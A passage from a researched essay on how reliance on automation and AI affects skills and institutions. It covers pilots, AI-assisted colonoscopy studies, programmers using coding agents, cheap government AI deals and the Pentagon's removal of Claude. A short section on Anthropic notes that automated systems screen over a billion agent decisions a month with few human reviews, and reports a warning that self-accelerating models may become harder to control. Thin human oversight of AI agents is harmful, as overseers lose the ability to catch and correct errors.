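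The FAA advises airlines against quotas, such as ten hours of hand flying a month, unless scientific evidence supports the number. It wants captains to decide case by case, based on the weather, traffic, time of day and crew's experience. That makes sense for each flight, but it has the weakness that Alfred Kahn saw in the choices of Ithaca's rail travellers. A captain may have a good reason to leave the autopilot on each time, and so hardly ever practise. The simulator rule avoids this because the training date does not depend on anyone's judgement about a particular flight.

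Airlines also influence how much pilots practise flying manually. EASA, the European regulator, found that some European airlines required full automation at all times except take-off and landing, while others encouraged pilots to disconnect it whenever possible below a certain altitude.

Simulator training can also give false reassurance about pilots' skills. In its 2022 guidance, the FAA warns that many of the required hand-flown exercises are so familiar and repetitive that they may not measure a pilot's underlying skill. It recommends adding surprises, such as a visual approach flown by hand from 20 miles out without the usual aids.

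### Colonoscopies in four Polish centres

In a colonoscopy, a doctor guides a camera through the large bowel and looks for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. AI software can mark suspected growths on the live video. The standard measure of a doctor's performance is the *adenoma detection rate*, the share of examinations in which the doctor finds at least one adenoma. Higher rates are associated with fewer cancers later.

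Four Polish centres introduced such software in late 2021 as part of a trial that switched it on or off according to the date. The trial made it possible to see how doctors performed without the software after they had started using it, which a clinic that used it every day could not have done. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) compared unaided examinations from about three months before the software arrived with unaided examinations from the three months after. It left out the first 100 examinations at each centre after the software arrived, while the doctors got used to it. All 19 doctors were experienced, with more than 2,000 colonoscopies each.

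| Examinations | Number | Share in which the doctor found an adenoma or cancer |
|---|---|---|
| Before the software arrived | 795 | 28.4% |
| Afterwards, software off | 648 | 22.4% |
| Afterwards, software on | 734 | 25.3% |

The unaided rate fell by 6.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). At the old rate, the doctors would have found adenomas or cancers in about 184 of the 648 patients instead of 145. Adjusted for the patients' age and sex, the odds of finding one were 31% lower than before (odds ratio 0.69, interval 0.53 to 0.89). The number of advanced adenomas, the more dangerous kind, hardly changed, but they were so rare that the study could have missed a real difference.

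Marcin Romańczyk, who led the work, was surprised by the result and thought overreliance on AI might explain part of it, according to Rogelberg (2025) in Fortune.

### What else changed that winter

A before-and-after study can't separate the effect of the software from that of anything else that changed at the same time. The biggest known change was the number of patients. Poland suspended its bowel cancer screening programme on 1 January 2022, which freed the centres to take more people from their waiting lists. They did 795 of the relevant examinations in the first period and 1,382 in the second. The doctors may have been more rushed in the second period, and the study has no data on how long they spent looking. The extra patients may also have had fewer adenomas to find.

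Patients in the second period were slightly younger and included more men. Budzyń and colleagues adjusted for some differences between the patients, but they did not know why 37% had been referred. They also acknowledge that the results at some centres could reflect regression to the mean, the tendency of an unusually high figure to be followed by a more ordinary one. The rate fell by 12.1 points at the centre where it started highest, at 39.7%, and by much less at the two centres where it started near 22%. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, adds seasonal variation and longer-term trends as possible explanations.

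The results with the software on give another reason for doubt. If the software helped and nothing else had changed, doctors using it should have found adenomas more often than before it arrived. They found them less often, in 25.3% of examinations, though that difference could be due to chance. A fall both with and without the software could mean that patients had fewer adenomas or doctors had less time. It could also mean that doctors had become less attentive in general, so the software can't be ruled out as a cause.

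Budzyń and colleagues use the same figures to question trials of this software, which usually compare examinations with and without it. If doctors who use it on some days perform worse on the others, these trials will overstate how much it helps.

Even if the software caused the whole fall, "deskilling" may be the wrong word. These doctors had practiced for more than 27 years on average and are unlikely to have forgotten in three months what an adenoma looks like. Budzyń and colleagues suggest that the doctors became less motivated, less focused and less responsible when they worked without the software. They cite an earlier eye-tracking experiment in which doctors moved their eyes less when they used AI. A habit of looking less carefully could harm patients as much as a lost skill, but it might be much easier to reverse.

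### The Norwegian trial

In *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026) tested what happens when doctors stop using the software. Yuichi Mori also worked on the Polish study. In the trial, thirteen Norwegian doctors did 5,013 colonoscopies in three phases, first without the software, then with it and then without it again. The researchers counted the examinations in which a doctor found at least one polyp (any growth, whether or not it is an adenoma) of 5 millimetres or more.

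| Doctors | Before the software | With the software | After its removal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seven inexperienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| Six experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

Pedersen and colleagues found no significant loss of skill in either group. The inexperienced doctors seem to have kept some of their improvement, but the three who had found polyps least often at the start each did 25 or fewer examinations in the last phase, which raised the group's average. When the analysis adjusted for differences between the doctors, the improvement almost disappeared (odds ratio 1.03, interval 0.79 to 1.34). The odds ratio is not adjusted for differences between the patients, who were older in the last phase and so more likely to have polyps.

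For the experienced doctors, the odds ratio was 0.93, with an interval from 0.76 to 1.12. At their starting rate, that range runs from a fall of about five percentage points to a rise of about two. The trial is therefore evidence against a lasting loss as large as the one in Poland, but it could have missed a smaller one. Three of the six experienced doctors found polyps more often at the end than at the beginning, and the other three found them less often.

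This study differed from the Polish one in that the Norwegian doctors had stopped using the software, while the Polish doctors were still using it on other days. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that any harm may disappear after doctors stop using the software, which would fit a change in attention better than a loss of skill. The two studies also used different software and different measures, and the Norwegian measure leaves out small adenomas.

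The Norwegian trial has weaknesses too. Every doctor went through the phases in the same order, so any general improvement over the three and a half years could have hidden a loss of skill. Some of the inexperienced doctors did so few examinations in the last phase that the trial could also have missed a modest lasting effect on inexperienced doctors as a group.

A three-year study by Okumura and colleagues also found that doctors' detection without the software did not decline after it was introduced. An editorial on that study, *Long-term learning and not deskilling*, calls this a reassuring signal. Pedersen and colleagues are more cautious, because doctors may have improved over three years for other reasons. The evidence against lasting deskilling is now somewhat stronger than the evidence for it, but nobody has repeated the Polish comparison with a design that could establish the cause.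 Budzyń and colleagues called for a randomised crossover trial, in which each doctor would work both with and without the software, in an order decided by chance.

### Learning with the machine on

Most of this research concerns people who learned their skill before the machine arrived. Casner and colleagues warned that their finding about hand flying assumes that pilots master it at the start, and might not hold if airlines cut back on basic training. Even the inexperienced Norwegians had done at least 100 colonoscopies before the trial began.

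*The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training* (Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues, 2025) compared doctors who had used AI from the start of their training with doctors who had trained without it. In their later, independent work, those who had trained with AI did better on measures of quality. This is encouraging, since software that points out growths might teach a beginner what to look for. But the study followed only six doctors, so the difference could easily come from the individuals in each group. The same uncertainty applies to programmers who learn with AI.

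Training with a machine probably does the least harm when beginners still have to do the task themselves. In colonoscopy, the doctor moves the camera and decides what to do about each mark on the screen. A flight management computer, by contrast, can do much of the navigation without similar effort from the pilot.

### When a lost skill matters

Any loss of skill has to be weighed against the benefit of AI while it is in use. A meta-analysis of 20 randomised trials, cited by Budzyń and colleagues, found that AI raised the adenoma detection rate by 8.1 percentage points. Results from everyday practice show a smaller benefit. In *Impact of AI-aided colonoscopy in clinical practice*, a randomised trial, experienced doctors found adenomas in 43% of examinations without AI and 44% with it. The Norwegian trial found a clear benefit only for inexperienced doctors.

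Suppose that the software adds 8.1 points when it is on, and that using it costs doctors 6.0 points when it is off. If it is on for a share *f* of examinations, the average change in the detection rate is

8.1*f* − 6.0(1 − *f*)

This is positive when the software is on for more than about 43% of examinations. But if the trials overstated the benefit, as Budzyń and colleagues suspect, the gain over the doctors' old rate might be only 2.1 points, and the software would have to be on for more than 74% of examinations. A centre that used it every other day would gain about one point under the first assumption and lose about two under the second. A centre where the software failed in only 1% of examinations would gain under both assumptions.

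So even if AI fully explains the Polish result, it is mainly an argument against using the software irregularly. A clinic that keeps the software on and has a reliable supplier could accept some loss of unaided skill and still find more adenomas. If the software broke down for a day, the clinic could postpone non-urgent examinations. It would be worse if the outage were long, or if the supplier withdrew the product after most of the doctors who had worked without it had retired.

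The same calculation would be misleading for flying, because a crew cannot postpone a flight that is already in the air. Pilots also need their own skill most when the automation fails or disconnects, and the cause may also have made the aircraft harder to fly. An airline could have excellent average results for years while its crews became less able to handle such a failure.

Pilots need some of these skills even while the automation is working. The FAA expects each pilot to know where the aircraft is and where it should be going, and to be ready to take over. A pilot who has stopped following the route is less likely to notice that someone has entered the wrong one. Casner and colleagues therefore propose that pilots monitor the automation more closely, as an alternative to practicing more without it, though they doubt that people can keep paying attention to a system that rarely fails.

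Radio beacons are a fallback for navigation if someone jams GPS, but in the simulator 15 of the 16 pilots made at least one significant error when they had to use them.

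## Software work: from autocomplete to AI that writes most of the code

In about five years, many programmers have gone from typing their own code to supervising AI that writes it for them. Most programmers aren't required to practise coding by hand, whereas airline pilots must practise certain manoeuvres by hand at least every two years.

### From lines to whole tasks

GitHub Copilot, the first widely used AI coding assistant, appeared in 2021 and worked much like autocomplete on a phone. When a programmer began a line, Copilot suggested the rest, or sometimes a whole function (a block of code that does one job). She still chose what to write next and saw each suggestion before accepting it, but she gave up typing routine code and remembering its exact wording.

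In *The Impact of AI on Developer Productivity* (2023), Peng, Kalliamvakou and colleagues had programmers write a simple web server as fast as they could, and those with Copilot finished 55.8% faster. Three of the four researchers worked for Microsoft or its subsidiary GitHub, which sells Copilot. The task was also small and self-contained, whereas many programmers spend their days changing large programs that other people wrote.

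Programmers could hand more of their work to chatbots such as ChatGPT. They could describe a function and paste the answer into their program, or paste in an error message and ask for a fix. Developers interviewed for *The Evolution of Information Seeking in Software Development* (2024) liked how quickly they could broaden their skills this way. But some were learning less about *debugging*, or finding out why a program goes wrong, because they could "just throw the error" to ChatGPT. Others said that correcting the AI's suggestions also took creative thinking.

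An *agent* takes a goal, such as fixing a reported fault, then reads and edits the files, runs the program and tries again if it fails. The programmer no longer sees each change as it happens and may be working on something else. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models and an agent called Claude Code, examined about 400,000 Claude Code sessions from October 2025 to April 2026. It found that people made about 70% of the planning decisions but only about 20% of the decisions on how to carry out the plans. Tasks have also grown longer. *When AI builds itself*, a June 2026 Anthropic report, cites a test in which one of the company's models could handle tasks at least 16 hours long.

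In an earlier survey, Anthropic asked its staff which tasks they gave to Claude. Engineers tended to hand over work that was easy to check, unimportant or boring, and most employees said they could "fully delegate" no more than a fifth of their work. Those choices are sensible, but programmers often get to know a large program by doing dull jobs on it, so handing over those jobs may save them time but leave them understanding the program less well.

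### What the headline figures count

Anthropic's own figures are the most striking. It reported the first of them in its stock market listing documents, which LeMagIT's *90 % du code de Claude est désormais écrit par Claude* (2026) covered in October, and the others in a September post, *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*. For comparison, METR (2026), a non-profit that tests AI systems, gives a figure for GitHub, the website where millions of programmers store their code.

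| Share | What it is a share of | Who measured it |
|---|---|---|
| Over 90% | Contributions to Anthropic's codebase in September 2026 that Claude wrote | Anthropic |
| 26% | Anthropic's AI research and development work in August 2026 that Claude "led" | Anthropic, using Claude to rate tasks |
| About 90% | The same work in which Claude at least "collaborated" | Anthropic, using Claude to rate tasks |
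| About 4% | Saved changes on GitHub in early 2026 whose author was Claude Code | Cited by METR |

The last figure covers only one company's agent and is most of a year old, but it suggests that Anthropic is far from typical.

The first figure covers code added in September, not Anthropic's whole codebase. The company gave the lower figure in June, as reported in The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*. According to the filing, as reported in 金融界's *Anthropic披露，2026年9月其代码库超90%贡献内容由Claude编写* (2026), each engineer contributed more than 45 times as much code per day in the third quarter as in 2024.

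These two numbers don't show whether people write less code than they used to. Suppose an engineer contributed 100 lines a day in 2024. Forty-five times that is 4,500 lines. If Claude wrote 90% of them, people wrote the other 450, more than four times as many as before. If Claude wrote 98%, people wrote 90, slightly fewer than before. "Over 90%" is consistent with either case, and Anthropic may not count contributions in lines.

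More code does not necessarily mean more useful work. In October 2025 Redwood Research, an AI safety group, guessed that engineers whose AI wrote 90% of their code would be less than twice as productive, because AI makes it easy to produce code of very little value.

The 26% figure measures something closer to responsibility for a task. It uses a scale from 0 to 5 that the research group Epoch AI proposed. At level 4, Claude "leads" a task, meaning it can complete most of it from a general instruction while a person supervises. At level 3, "collaboration", it does large chunks of the work under close human direction (Huamani, 2026, *Anthropic says its model Claude is helping to build the next version*). No task reached level 5, at which AI works without people.

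IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026) describes how Anthropic calculated the 26% figure. The company drew about 15,000 tasks from July 2026 work records, Slack messages and other documents, and sorted them into 378 detailed types. Claude then investigated how staff did each type of task, and a separate Claude model assigned the level. By this method, the share that Claude led was under 1% in February, though Reuters' *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work* (2026) dates a 1% figure to March. The rise is too large to be explained by rounding, but the two Claude models could easily misjudge Claude's role in the same way.

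In an outside assessment made between August and October, METR found that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks at about twice its earlier pace, according to *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026). METR tentatively credited AI with about 80% of the current acceleration. On the simplest reading, losing AI assistance would reduce Anthropic's pace from 2 times its earlier level to about 1.2 times, a drop of 40%. That could seriously harm a company racing its rivals, even if every engineer could still program perfectly well.

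That estimate is shaky. The speed-up ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on how METR analysed the benchmarks. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) also reports that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative.

Giving up AI would probably also disrupt software work less than the volume of AI-written code suggests. Epoch AI points out that engineers without AI would build less, or build differently, instead of writing the same code by hand. In the staff survey, Anthropic employees said they would not otherwise have done 27% of the work they did with Claude. Losing that work would return them to where they were before they used Claude.

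### The programmers who would not work by hand

METR learned how attached programmers had become to AI when it tried to repeat a study from early 2025, which had found that experienced programmers took 19% longer on their tasks when they could use AI. It started the new trial that August with 57 programmers, including ten from the first study, who submitted more than 800 tasks from their own projects. The programmers described each task in advance, and METR then randomly assigned whether they could use AI for it.

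More programmers than before declined to take part in METR's study because they did not want to do half their work without AI. Among those who joined, 30% to 50% said they had kept some tasks out of the study because they did not want to do them without AI. METR concluded that it could not reliably estimate from the new data how much AI sped people up, and began to redesign the study.

Bowley (2026), in *METR's developer productivity research*, infers that developers now rely on AI so much that they won't work without it. Their refusal is better evidence of dependence than usage figures, because they had a real choice about giving AI up and said no. If working without AI had still been nearly as good, $50 an hour to work on their own projects should have persuaded more of them.

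But people also refuse to give up things that are merely pleasant. One programmer compared working without AI to "trying to get across the city walking" after getting used to taking an Uber, though someone used to Uber can still walk. Another avoided submitting tasks that AI could finish in two hours but that would take 20 hours by hand. He could presumably still do them, but any employer with a deadline would care about a tenfold delay.

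METR also cut the pay from $150 an hour in the first study to $50 in the second, and it thinks the cut probably contributed to the refusals. A refusal also doesn't show that AI was helping, because programmers in the first study believed that AI had sped them up when it had slowed them down. In a later survey by METR (2026), technical workers estimated that AI made their work twice as valuable in March 2026, up from 1.3 times a year before. METR's own staff gave the lowest estimates of any group, perhaps because they knew about the programmers' earlier mistake.

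Varying the pay would help separate these explanations. If a programmer refuses to work without AI for $50 but accepts $150 and finishes the task, she strongly prefers using AI but can still work without it. If she accepts $150 and then cannot finish, she has lost that ability. METR is considering shorter, more intensive experiments with higher pay, which would also bring back some of the people who refused.

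An outage of a coding assistant would test the same thing, though usually nobody is timing the work. METR's trial resembled a series of small planned outages, because after choosing a task, a programmer learned about half the time that she had to do it without AI. For the ten returning programmers, tasks took an estimated 18% less time with AI (95% confidence interval from 38% less to 9% more), which means they took about 22% longer without it. For the 47 new recruits, the estimated saving was only 4%. Both savings could have been due to chance.

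On the tasks they submitted, most of these people seem to have relied on AI without yet depending on it. They had a median of ten years' experience, and most had learned to program long before agents existed. But some were less likely to finish a task when they could not use AI, and one finished none of the tasks that had to be done without it. The trial also left out the people and tasks for which AI probably mattered most, so METR thinks the results likely understate the benefit of AI. They would understate the harm of losing AI for the same reason.

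### Learning a new library with an assistant

The experienced doctors in the Polish and Norwegian colonoscopy studies already had the skill that AI might erode, but programmers have to keep learning because they regularly come across unfamiliar *libraries* (collections of ready-made code for particular purposes). Shen and Tamkin (2026) ran a randomised trial at Anthropic, reported in *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, to test how access to an AI assistant affects that learning.

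The study had 52 participants, who all used the programming language Python at least once a week. None had used Trio, a Python library that helps a program do several things at once, such as waiting for data while keeping a timer running. They had up to 35 minutes to complete two tasks with Trio. Half worked without AI, and half had a chatbot, running OpenAI's GPT-4o, that had access to their code and could write the full solution on request. Everyone then took a 14-question quiz without AI on the ideas behind Trio, reading code and debugging.

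The group with AI averaged 50% on the quiz and the group without it averaged 67%, according to Anthropic's summary. The paper reports a slightly smaller but still substantial gap of 4.15 points out of 27, or about 15 percentage points (0.74 standard deviations, p = 0.01). The gap was widest on debugging. The group without AI had run into more errors and had to fix them, which is probably how they learned to debug.

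Those who used AI gained little in return. They finished about two minutes sooner on average, a difference that could be due to chance. However, all 26 of them completed both tasks, while four of the 26 people without AI did not. Some AI users spent up to 11 minutes writing questions to the chatbot.

How people used the assistant seemed to matter more than whether they had it. Four participants had it write everything and finished fastest, in 19.5 minutes on average, but scored 39%. Seven who asked it only about concepts and wrote the code themselves took 22 minutes and scored 65%. Two had it write the code, then questioned it until they understood, and scored 86%. These groups are tiny, and people chose their own approach, so the high scorers may have been more curious or able to begin with.

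The trial covered about an hour, with the quiz straight after the tasks, so nobody knows whether the difference would have lasted a month, or whether people who used AI would have caught up when they next needed Trio. Anthropic describes the participants as mostly junior, but more than half had been coding for at least seven years. The trial also used an old model, GPT-4o, as a chatbot that answered questions rather than an agent that does the whole job. Shen and Tamkin expect a greater loss with agents, since people would not have to write questions, which is plausible but was not tested in this trial.

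*When the Scaffold Stays On* (2026), a much larger study, found mixed results among 10,419 users of Codeforces, a website for programming contests, from 2018 to 2025. It searched their practice records for a pattern meant to identify people who let AI replace their practice. Ordinary users who showed the pattern more strongly tended to improve more slowly. This wasn't true of users who had qualified for elite contests, and some of those who moved furthest towards the pattern even did better in contests that ban AI. The study suggests that such contests select people who use AI to practise more, though practice records can't show what people were thinking while they used AI.

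The early pilots of the Trio trial also showed how hard it is to stop people from using AI. In the first, 35% of the people who were supposed to work without AI used it anyway. After the researchers gave stricter warnings, about a quarter still used it. These were online workers in a hurry to finish, so this is weak evidence of dependence. But it means an employer who wants to know what staff can do without AI would have to watch them work.

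### The reply from compilers

Programmers can answer that they have always given up lower-level skills as their tools improved. In the 1950s, many wrote the instructions that a processor carries out. *Compilers*, programs that translate more readable languages into those instructions, then took over that work, and today few programmers could do the translation by hand. Later languages also automated memory management. Hardly anyone regrets these changes, because programmers used the time they saved to build things that would have taken far too long to write the old way.

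The reply is persuasive for some of the skills programmers are now losing. In one pilot of the Trio trial, regular Python users without AI got stuck on how to format text and handle errors in Python itself. The researchers wanted to test understanding of Trio, so they added hints. They also left code writing out of the quiz, because a programmer can look up exact syntax in seconds. If programmers forget syntax because they use AI, they have lost little.

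The loss of debugging skill is harder to dismiss. Programmers can nearly always trust a compiler's output because it translates a language with fixed rules. An AI agent has to infer what a person meant by a request in ordinary English, and it can write code that runs perfectly but does the wrong thing. Somebody has to notice the mistake, which takes debugging skill, and that is where Shen and Tamkin found the biggest loss. This may matter less if AI becomes much better than people at finding faults. People would still have to decide what the program should do, but they might need little knowledge of code to do so.

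A compiler also usually runs on the programmer's own computer and keeps working if its maker goes out of business. Most coding agents run on a supplier's machines, and the supplier can change the price, replace the model or suffer an outage. A firm could use a second supplier's agent as a fallback. It would still depend on AI, but no longer on one company's AI, and for many firms this would be far cheaper than keeping everybody in practice at working by hand. Staff would need to have already tried the second agent on the firm's own code, and it would not help if both agents ran in the same data centre.

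### Who decided what

Some firms have made a deliberate decision to adopt AI and ordered staff to use it. Others have applied softer pressure. Amazon ran an internal leaderboard of how much AI its employees used, and employees ran agents needlessly to climb it until the company shut it down, according to vibecodehq, a website that cites the Financial Times. These employees used AI more because their employer pushed them to, not because it was convenient.

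A manager who tells staff to use AI for every task can easily remove most of their practice at working without it, and never consider whether the firm should keep that ability. To decide that, managers would have to ask what the firm could still deliver if its agents stopped for a day or a month, and accept the answer. They might reasonably decide that the ability isn't worth keeping. Officials left a similar question undecided when they closed Loran-C, the ground-based backup for GPS.

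Anthropic is a harder case because it measures its own reliance on AI and publishes the results, so that reliance has not grown unnoticed. It has also warned that models that speed up their own development could become harder for people to understand or control. Its three published measurements cover AI's share of research, the oversight of agents and the use of computing power, but not how well the company could carry on without Claude.

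Anthropic would find it very hard to take back some of the work it has handed over to AI. Reuters reports that about 30,000 agents were working on Anthropic's main internal platform at any one time in August, and that an automatic system screened all of the more than one billion decisions they made that month. According to IT之家, another system reviews finished work and flags about 100,000 records a week, and people look at the 50 or so most urgent. At one minute per decision, checking a month's decisions would take more than 100,000 people working full time. To return to human checking, Anthropic would have to run far fewer agents.

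*When AI builds itself* quotes one employee, also quoted by Winsome Marketing, who describes days when everything breaks and "I have no idea what I've been up to anymore". This is one person's remark, and programmers had such days long before AI. But it describes a loss of understanding of code that still exists, which a count of AI-written code would not measure.

A firm can also lose the ability to work without AI even if every programmer keeps her skills. Suppose ten people maintain a program, and agents let five do the same work. As people leave, their manager saves salaries by not replacing them, since the work still gets done. After a few years, five remain. If the agents then become unavailable, those five can do only half the work, and anyone the firm hires will need months to learn the program.

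## Government offices: free offers, then the difficulty of leaving

In 2021 Microsoft offered US government agencies up to a year of free advanced security software, with consultants to install it. When the free period ended, many agencies began to pay. ProPublica, an investigative news organisation, reported in November 2024 that Microsoft's salespeople had counted on this because they knew how much work it would take an agency to switch back.

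AI companies have since made similar offers to US agencies, some for less than a dollar. In 2026, after a dispute with Anthropic, the Defense Department ordered Claude removed from its systems and found out how long it takes to remove an AI model.

### Microsoft's free year

Late in 2020, investigators discovered that Russian hackers had stolen data from federal agencies, partly through a flaw in a Microsoft product. Microsoft sold the government its best security tools only as part of its most expensive licence, the G5, which cost nearly 60% more than the G3 licence that many federal employees had. The White House wanted the tools included in existing licences, but Microsoft agreed only to provide them free for a limited period.

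Agencies had resisted the G5 bundle for years because other companies already sold them some of the same protection. An earlier free trial of a single Microsoft tool had attracted fewer agencies than the company hoped, so this time consultants worked inside the agencies, set up the software and trained staff to use it. Salespeople also advised agencies to save money by cancelling rival products that the bundle made redundant, and agencies that did so no longer had those products to fall back on.

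A free year can reverse an agency's decision, as an example with invented prices shows. Suppose an agency pays 100 a year for the G3 and 50 for rival security tools. The G5 costs 160, so the agency turns it down and saves 10. Then Microsoft offers the upgrade free for a year, and the agency cancels the rival tools. At renewal, going back would cost 150 a year plus a one-time 30 to reinstall the old tools and retrain staff, or 180 in the first year. Staying would cost 160, so an agency that budgets one year at a time will stay. Microsoft could raise its price to almost 180 before leaving looked cheaper.

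The agency in this example hasn't lost money yet. It saved 50 during the free year and now pays 10 a year more than it used to, so the saving will cover the increase for five years if the price stays the same. But the agency will be in a weaker position whenever Microsoft wants to change the price.

Former salespeople told ProPublica that every Defense Department customer that took the offer, including all the military branches, paid for the G5 when renewals came due in 2022 and 2023. "It was explicit that this was the end game," one former sales leader said. A manager had asked for forecasts of which customers would eventually pay.

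Microsoft disputes this. Steve Faehl, who leads its security work for federal customers, said the company's only goal was to meet an urgent government request. He said agencies were free to use other suppliers and kept the upgrades because the software worked well. The Defense Department said it had tested several suppliers' products but would not say which. The renewals are consistent with both accounts, since agencies might renew because they were satisfied or because leaving was too difficult. The evidence about Microsoft's intentions comes from eight former employees, most of them anonymous. One who gave his name now works for a competitor that says it lost federal business. At the end of 2024, the Federal Trade Commission was investigating whether Microsoft's bundling had broken antitrust rules, according to Android Authority's *Microsoft faces FTC investigation for reeling in federal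 contracts with freebies* (2024).

### AI assistants for a dollar or less

The General Services Administration (GSA) buys goods and services for the rest of the federal government. On 6 August 2025, GSA (2025) announced that any agency could have ChatGPT Enterprise, the business version of OpenAI's chatbot, for $1. The price would last a year, according to OpenAI's *Providing ChatGPT to the entire U.S. federal workforce* (2025). Six days later Anthropic offered Claude for $1 to all three branches of government, and Google and xAI followed with lower prices.

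Three of the offers were due to end on 30 September 2026, according to FedScoop's *OneGov AI deals are ending*, but the dates had changed. A reseller had earlier advertised the Claude offer as ending on 10 August, and Google's was originally valid through 2026. The table shows the offers as of late November, according to GSA's web page *Buy SI*, where the agency now calls AI "super intelligence". Some prices are now per *token*, a short piece of text that AI companies count to measure use.

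| Supplier and product | Low introductory price | Terms in late November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, ChatGPT | $1 per agency | 50% off the price per token until December 2028 |
| Anthropic, Claude | $1 | 40% off the price per token until January 2029 |
| Google, Gemini | $0.47 per agency | Low price continues until February 2027 |
| xAI, Grok | $0.42 per agency | Low price continues until March 2027 |
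| Perplexity, Enterprise Pro | $0.25 per agency | Low price continues until March 2027 |

Jessica Tillipman, who studies government purchasing at George Washington University, warned in March that agencies would lose their bargaining power by the time they renewed. The first renewals went better than she predicted. OpenAI's new agreement has no minimum order or spending commitment, and the company dropped its monthly fee of $15 a user, according to FedScoop's *OpenAI, GSA strike OneGov deal for ChatGPT through 2028*. The contract is therefore easy to leave, because an agency that stops using ChatGPT stops paying for it.

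When the discounts end, ChatGPT will cost agencies twice as much per token and Claude two thirds more, if list prices haven't changed. Agencies may also be using far more tokens by then. Tillipman expects habit to keep them from switching more than any technical barrier will, since most people stay with a tool to avoid the trouble of moving. She said she would weep if she had to destroy her own Claude account, which holds all her projects.

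Staff may also keep using AI after their office ends a contract. FedScoop cites a Thomson Reuters study in which 27% of government professionals said they used AI tools that their organisation had not approved.

It is hard to tell how much agencies rely on these tools so far. GSA says its AI agreements have expanded access for about 3.5 million federal employees and saved about $1.4 billion, or $400 per employee. But employees who have access to a chatbot may not use it, and an agency saves $400 only if it would otherwise have spent it. OpenAI has counted more than a million users, including staff of state and local governments.

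### What agencies can skip when the price is a dollar

Before the agreement, an agency with 1,000 users would have paid $191,000 a year for ChatGPT Enterprise, according to the Washington Examiner's *GSA partners with OpenAI to give federal agencies access to ChatGPT*. To spend that much, officials have to find the money, explain why the agency needs the tool and usually invite rival bids. This process takes time, but it is when they are most likely to ask how the agency would manage if it later had to give up the tool.

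When a tool costs $1, a government office doesn't have to cut anything else from its budget and has little reason to hold a competition for a better price. The larger costs come later, when staff have changed their procedures to suit the tool and the supplier sets a new price. Tillipman made a similar criticism of Microsoft's offer, saying that free services let the government bypass competition and then locked it in for future purchases.

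The AI agreements did get some review. GSA negotiated them centrally, and it requires cloud services to have, or be applying for, a security authorisation under the federal FedRAMP programme. Former employees told ProPublica that the programme is now little more than a rubber stamp, though GSA says it has strengthened oversight. But even a strict security check would not show whether an agency could still do its work without the tool.

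GSA says it made the agreements because agencies wanted to try AI before committing to a lengthy purchase. That is reasonable, since a cheap trial can show that hardly anyone uses a tool before the agency has spent $191,000 on it, and GSA advises agencies to start with a small group and measure the results. But if the trial covers the whole agency and lasts a year, officials make their first serious decision about the tool when staff already use it every day, much like a board that signs a contract for a tool every department has already adopted.

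### How Claude entered military systems

US defence and intelligence agencies have used Claude since 2024. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) gives the history, most of which neither side disputed. From March 2025, the Defense Department, which now calls itself the Department of War, used versions of Claude made for national security work, which it accessed through the platforms of Anthropic's partners. Other contractors built Claude into products they sold to the government, or used it to make those products.

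One of these products was the Maven Smart System, which the data company Palantir built to analyse intelligence and help the military select targets. Maven ran Claude during the 2026 Iran war, according to a Washington Post report cited in McNamee's *Defence tech companies drop Claude after Pentagon blacklists Anthropic*.

Officials made some large decisions about Claude, including giving Anthropic a Top Secret clearance after 18 months of vetting. In July 2025, the Defense Department also awarded the company a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million. Vincent (2026) reported in *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* that the department's technology chief, Under Secretary Emil Michael, later said it had been a mistake for the Pentagon to be "solely reliant on one model", but he did not say that anyone had chosen to rely on only one.

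### Seven months to leave

In autumn 2025 the department asked Anthropic to drop its restrictions and allow the military "all lawful uses" of Claude. Anthropic gave up most of the restrictions but kept its bans on lethal autonomous warfare and on mass surveillance of Americans. An official told Axios that the department might end the partnership but would need "an orderly replacement" (*Pentagon threatens to cut off Anthropic in AI safeguards dispute*, 2026).

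On 24 February 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave Anthropic three days to accept. If it refused, he said, he would declare the company a supply chain risk and shut it out of military work. He warned that he might instead use the Defense Production Act to force Anthropic to supply Claude without the restrictions, on the grounds that Claude was essential to national security.

Anthropic refused. On 27 February President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using its products, and Hegseth gave Anthropic six months to hand its military work to another supplier, according to Bloomberg Law's *US Bars Anthropic Products From Agencies, Contractors* (2026). On 6 March the department's chief information officer ordered staff to remove the products as soon as practical and within 180 days, a deadline that passed on 2 September. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude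 Supply Label* (2026) gives the 6 March date in its summary of the appeals court's later opinion.

Some units moved quickly. *US Marine Corps will not be using Claude AI LLMs* (Rozouvan and Barton) reports that a Marine Corps colonel said on 20 March that the Marines would not use Claude in Maven. Michael said all the work on Maven had moved to other models months before September. But on 10 September, eight days after the 180-day limit, he said the whole move was about 90% complete. In early October, *美 국방부·앤트로픽 갈등⋯'클로드' 퇴출* (정, 2026) cited the BBC in reporting that the department had stopped using Claude, later than planned because Claude was in so many systems.

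These reports do not name the systems that took longest or give the exit cost. The appeals court said Hegseth had wanted a clean break to avoid the delay and expense of examining every possible use of Claude by each main contractor, which suggests that the department had no complete list of those uses. Because Claude was partly supplied through other companies' products, the department could not remove it just by ending its own agreement with Anthropic.

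Shyam Sankar, Palantir's technology chief, said in October that replacing Anthropic's AI had not affected operations (Stan, 2026, *Palantir’s Shyam Sankar says the Pentagon has replaced Anthropic’s AI*). Michael said that Maven's users liked the newer versions of ChatGPT much better than Claude, and found Grok faster than both. Both men have reasons to call the move a success, and neither gave measurements. But their account is plausible because several companies had competing models ready.

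Seven months also gave the department a long time to prepare. It showed that it could replace Claude while Claude was still running, but nobody tested how it would manage with whatever it had ready if Anthropic's models failed without warning, as a satellite signal can.

### The two accounts, and the courts

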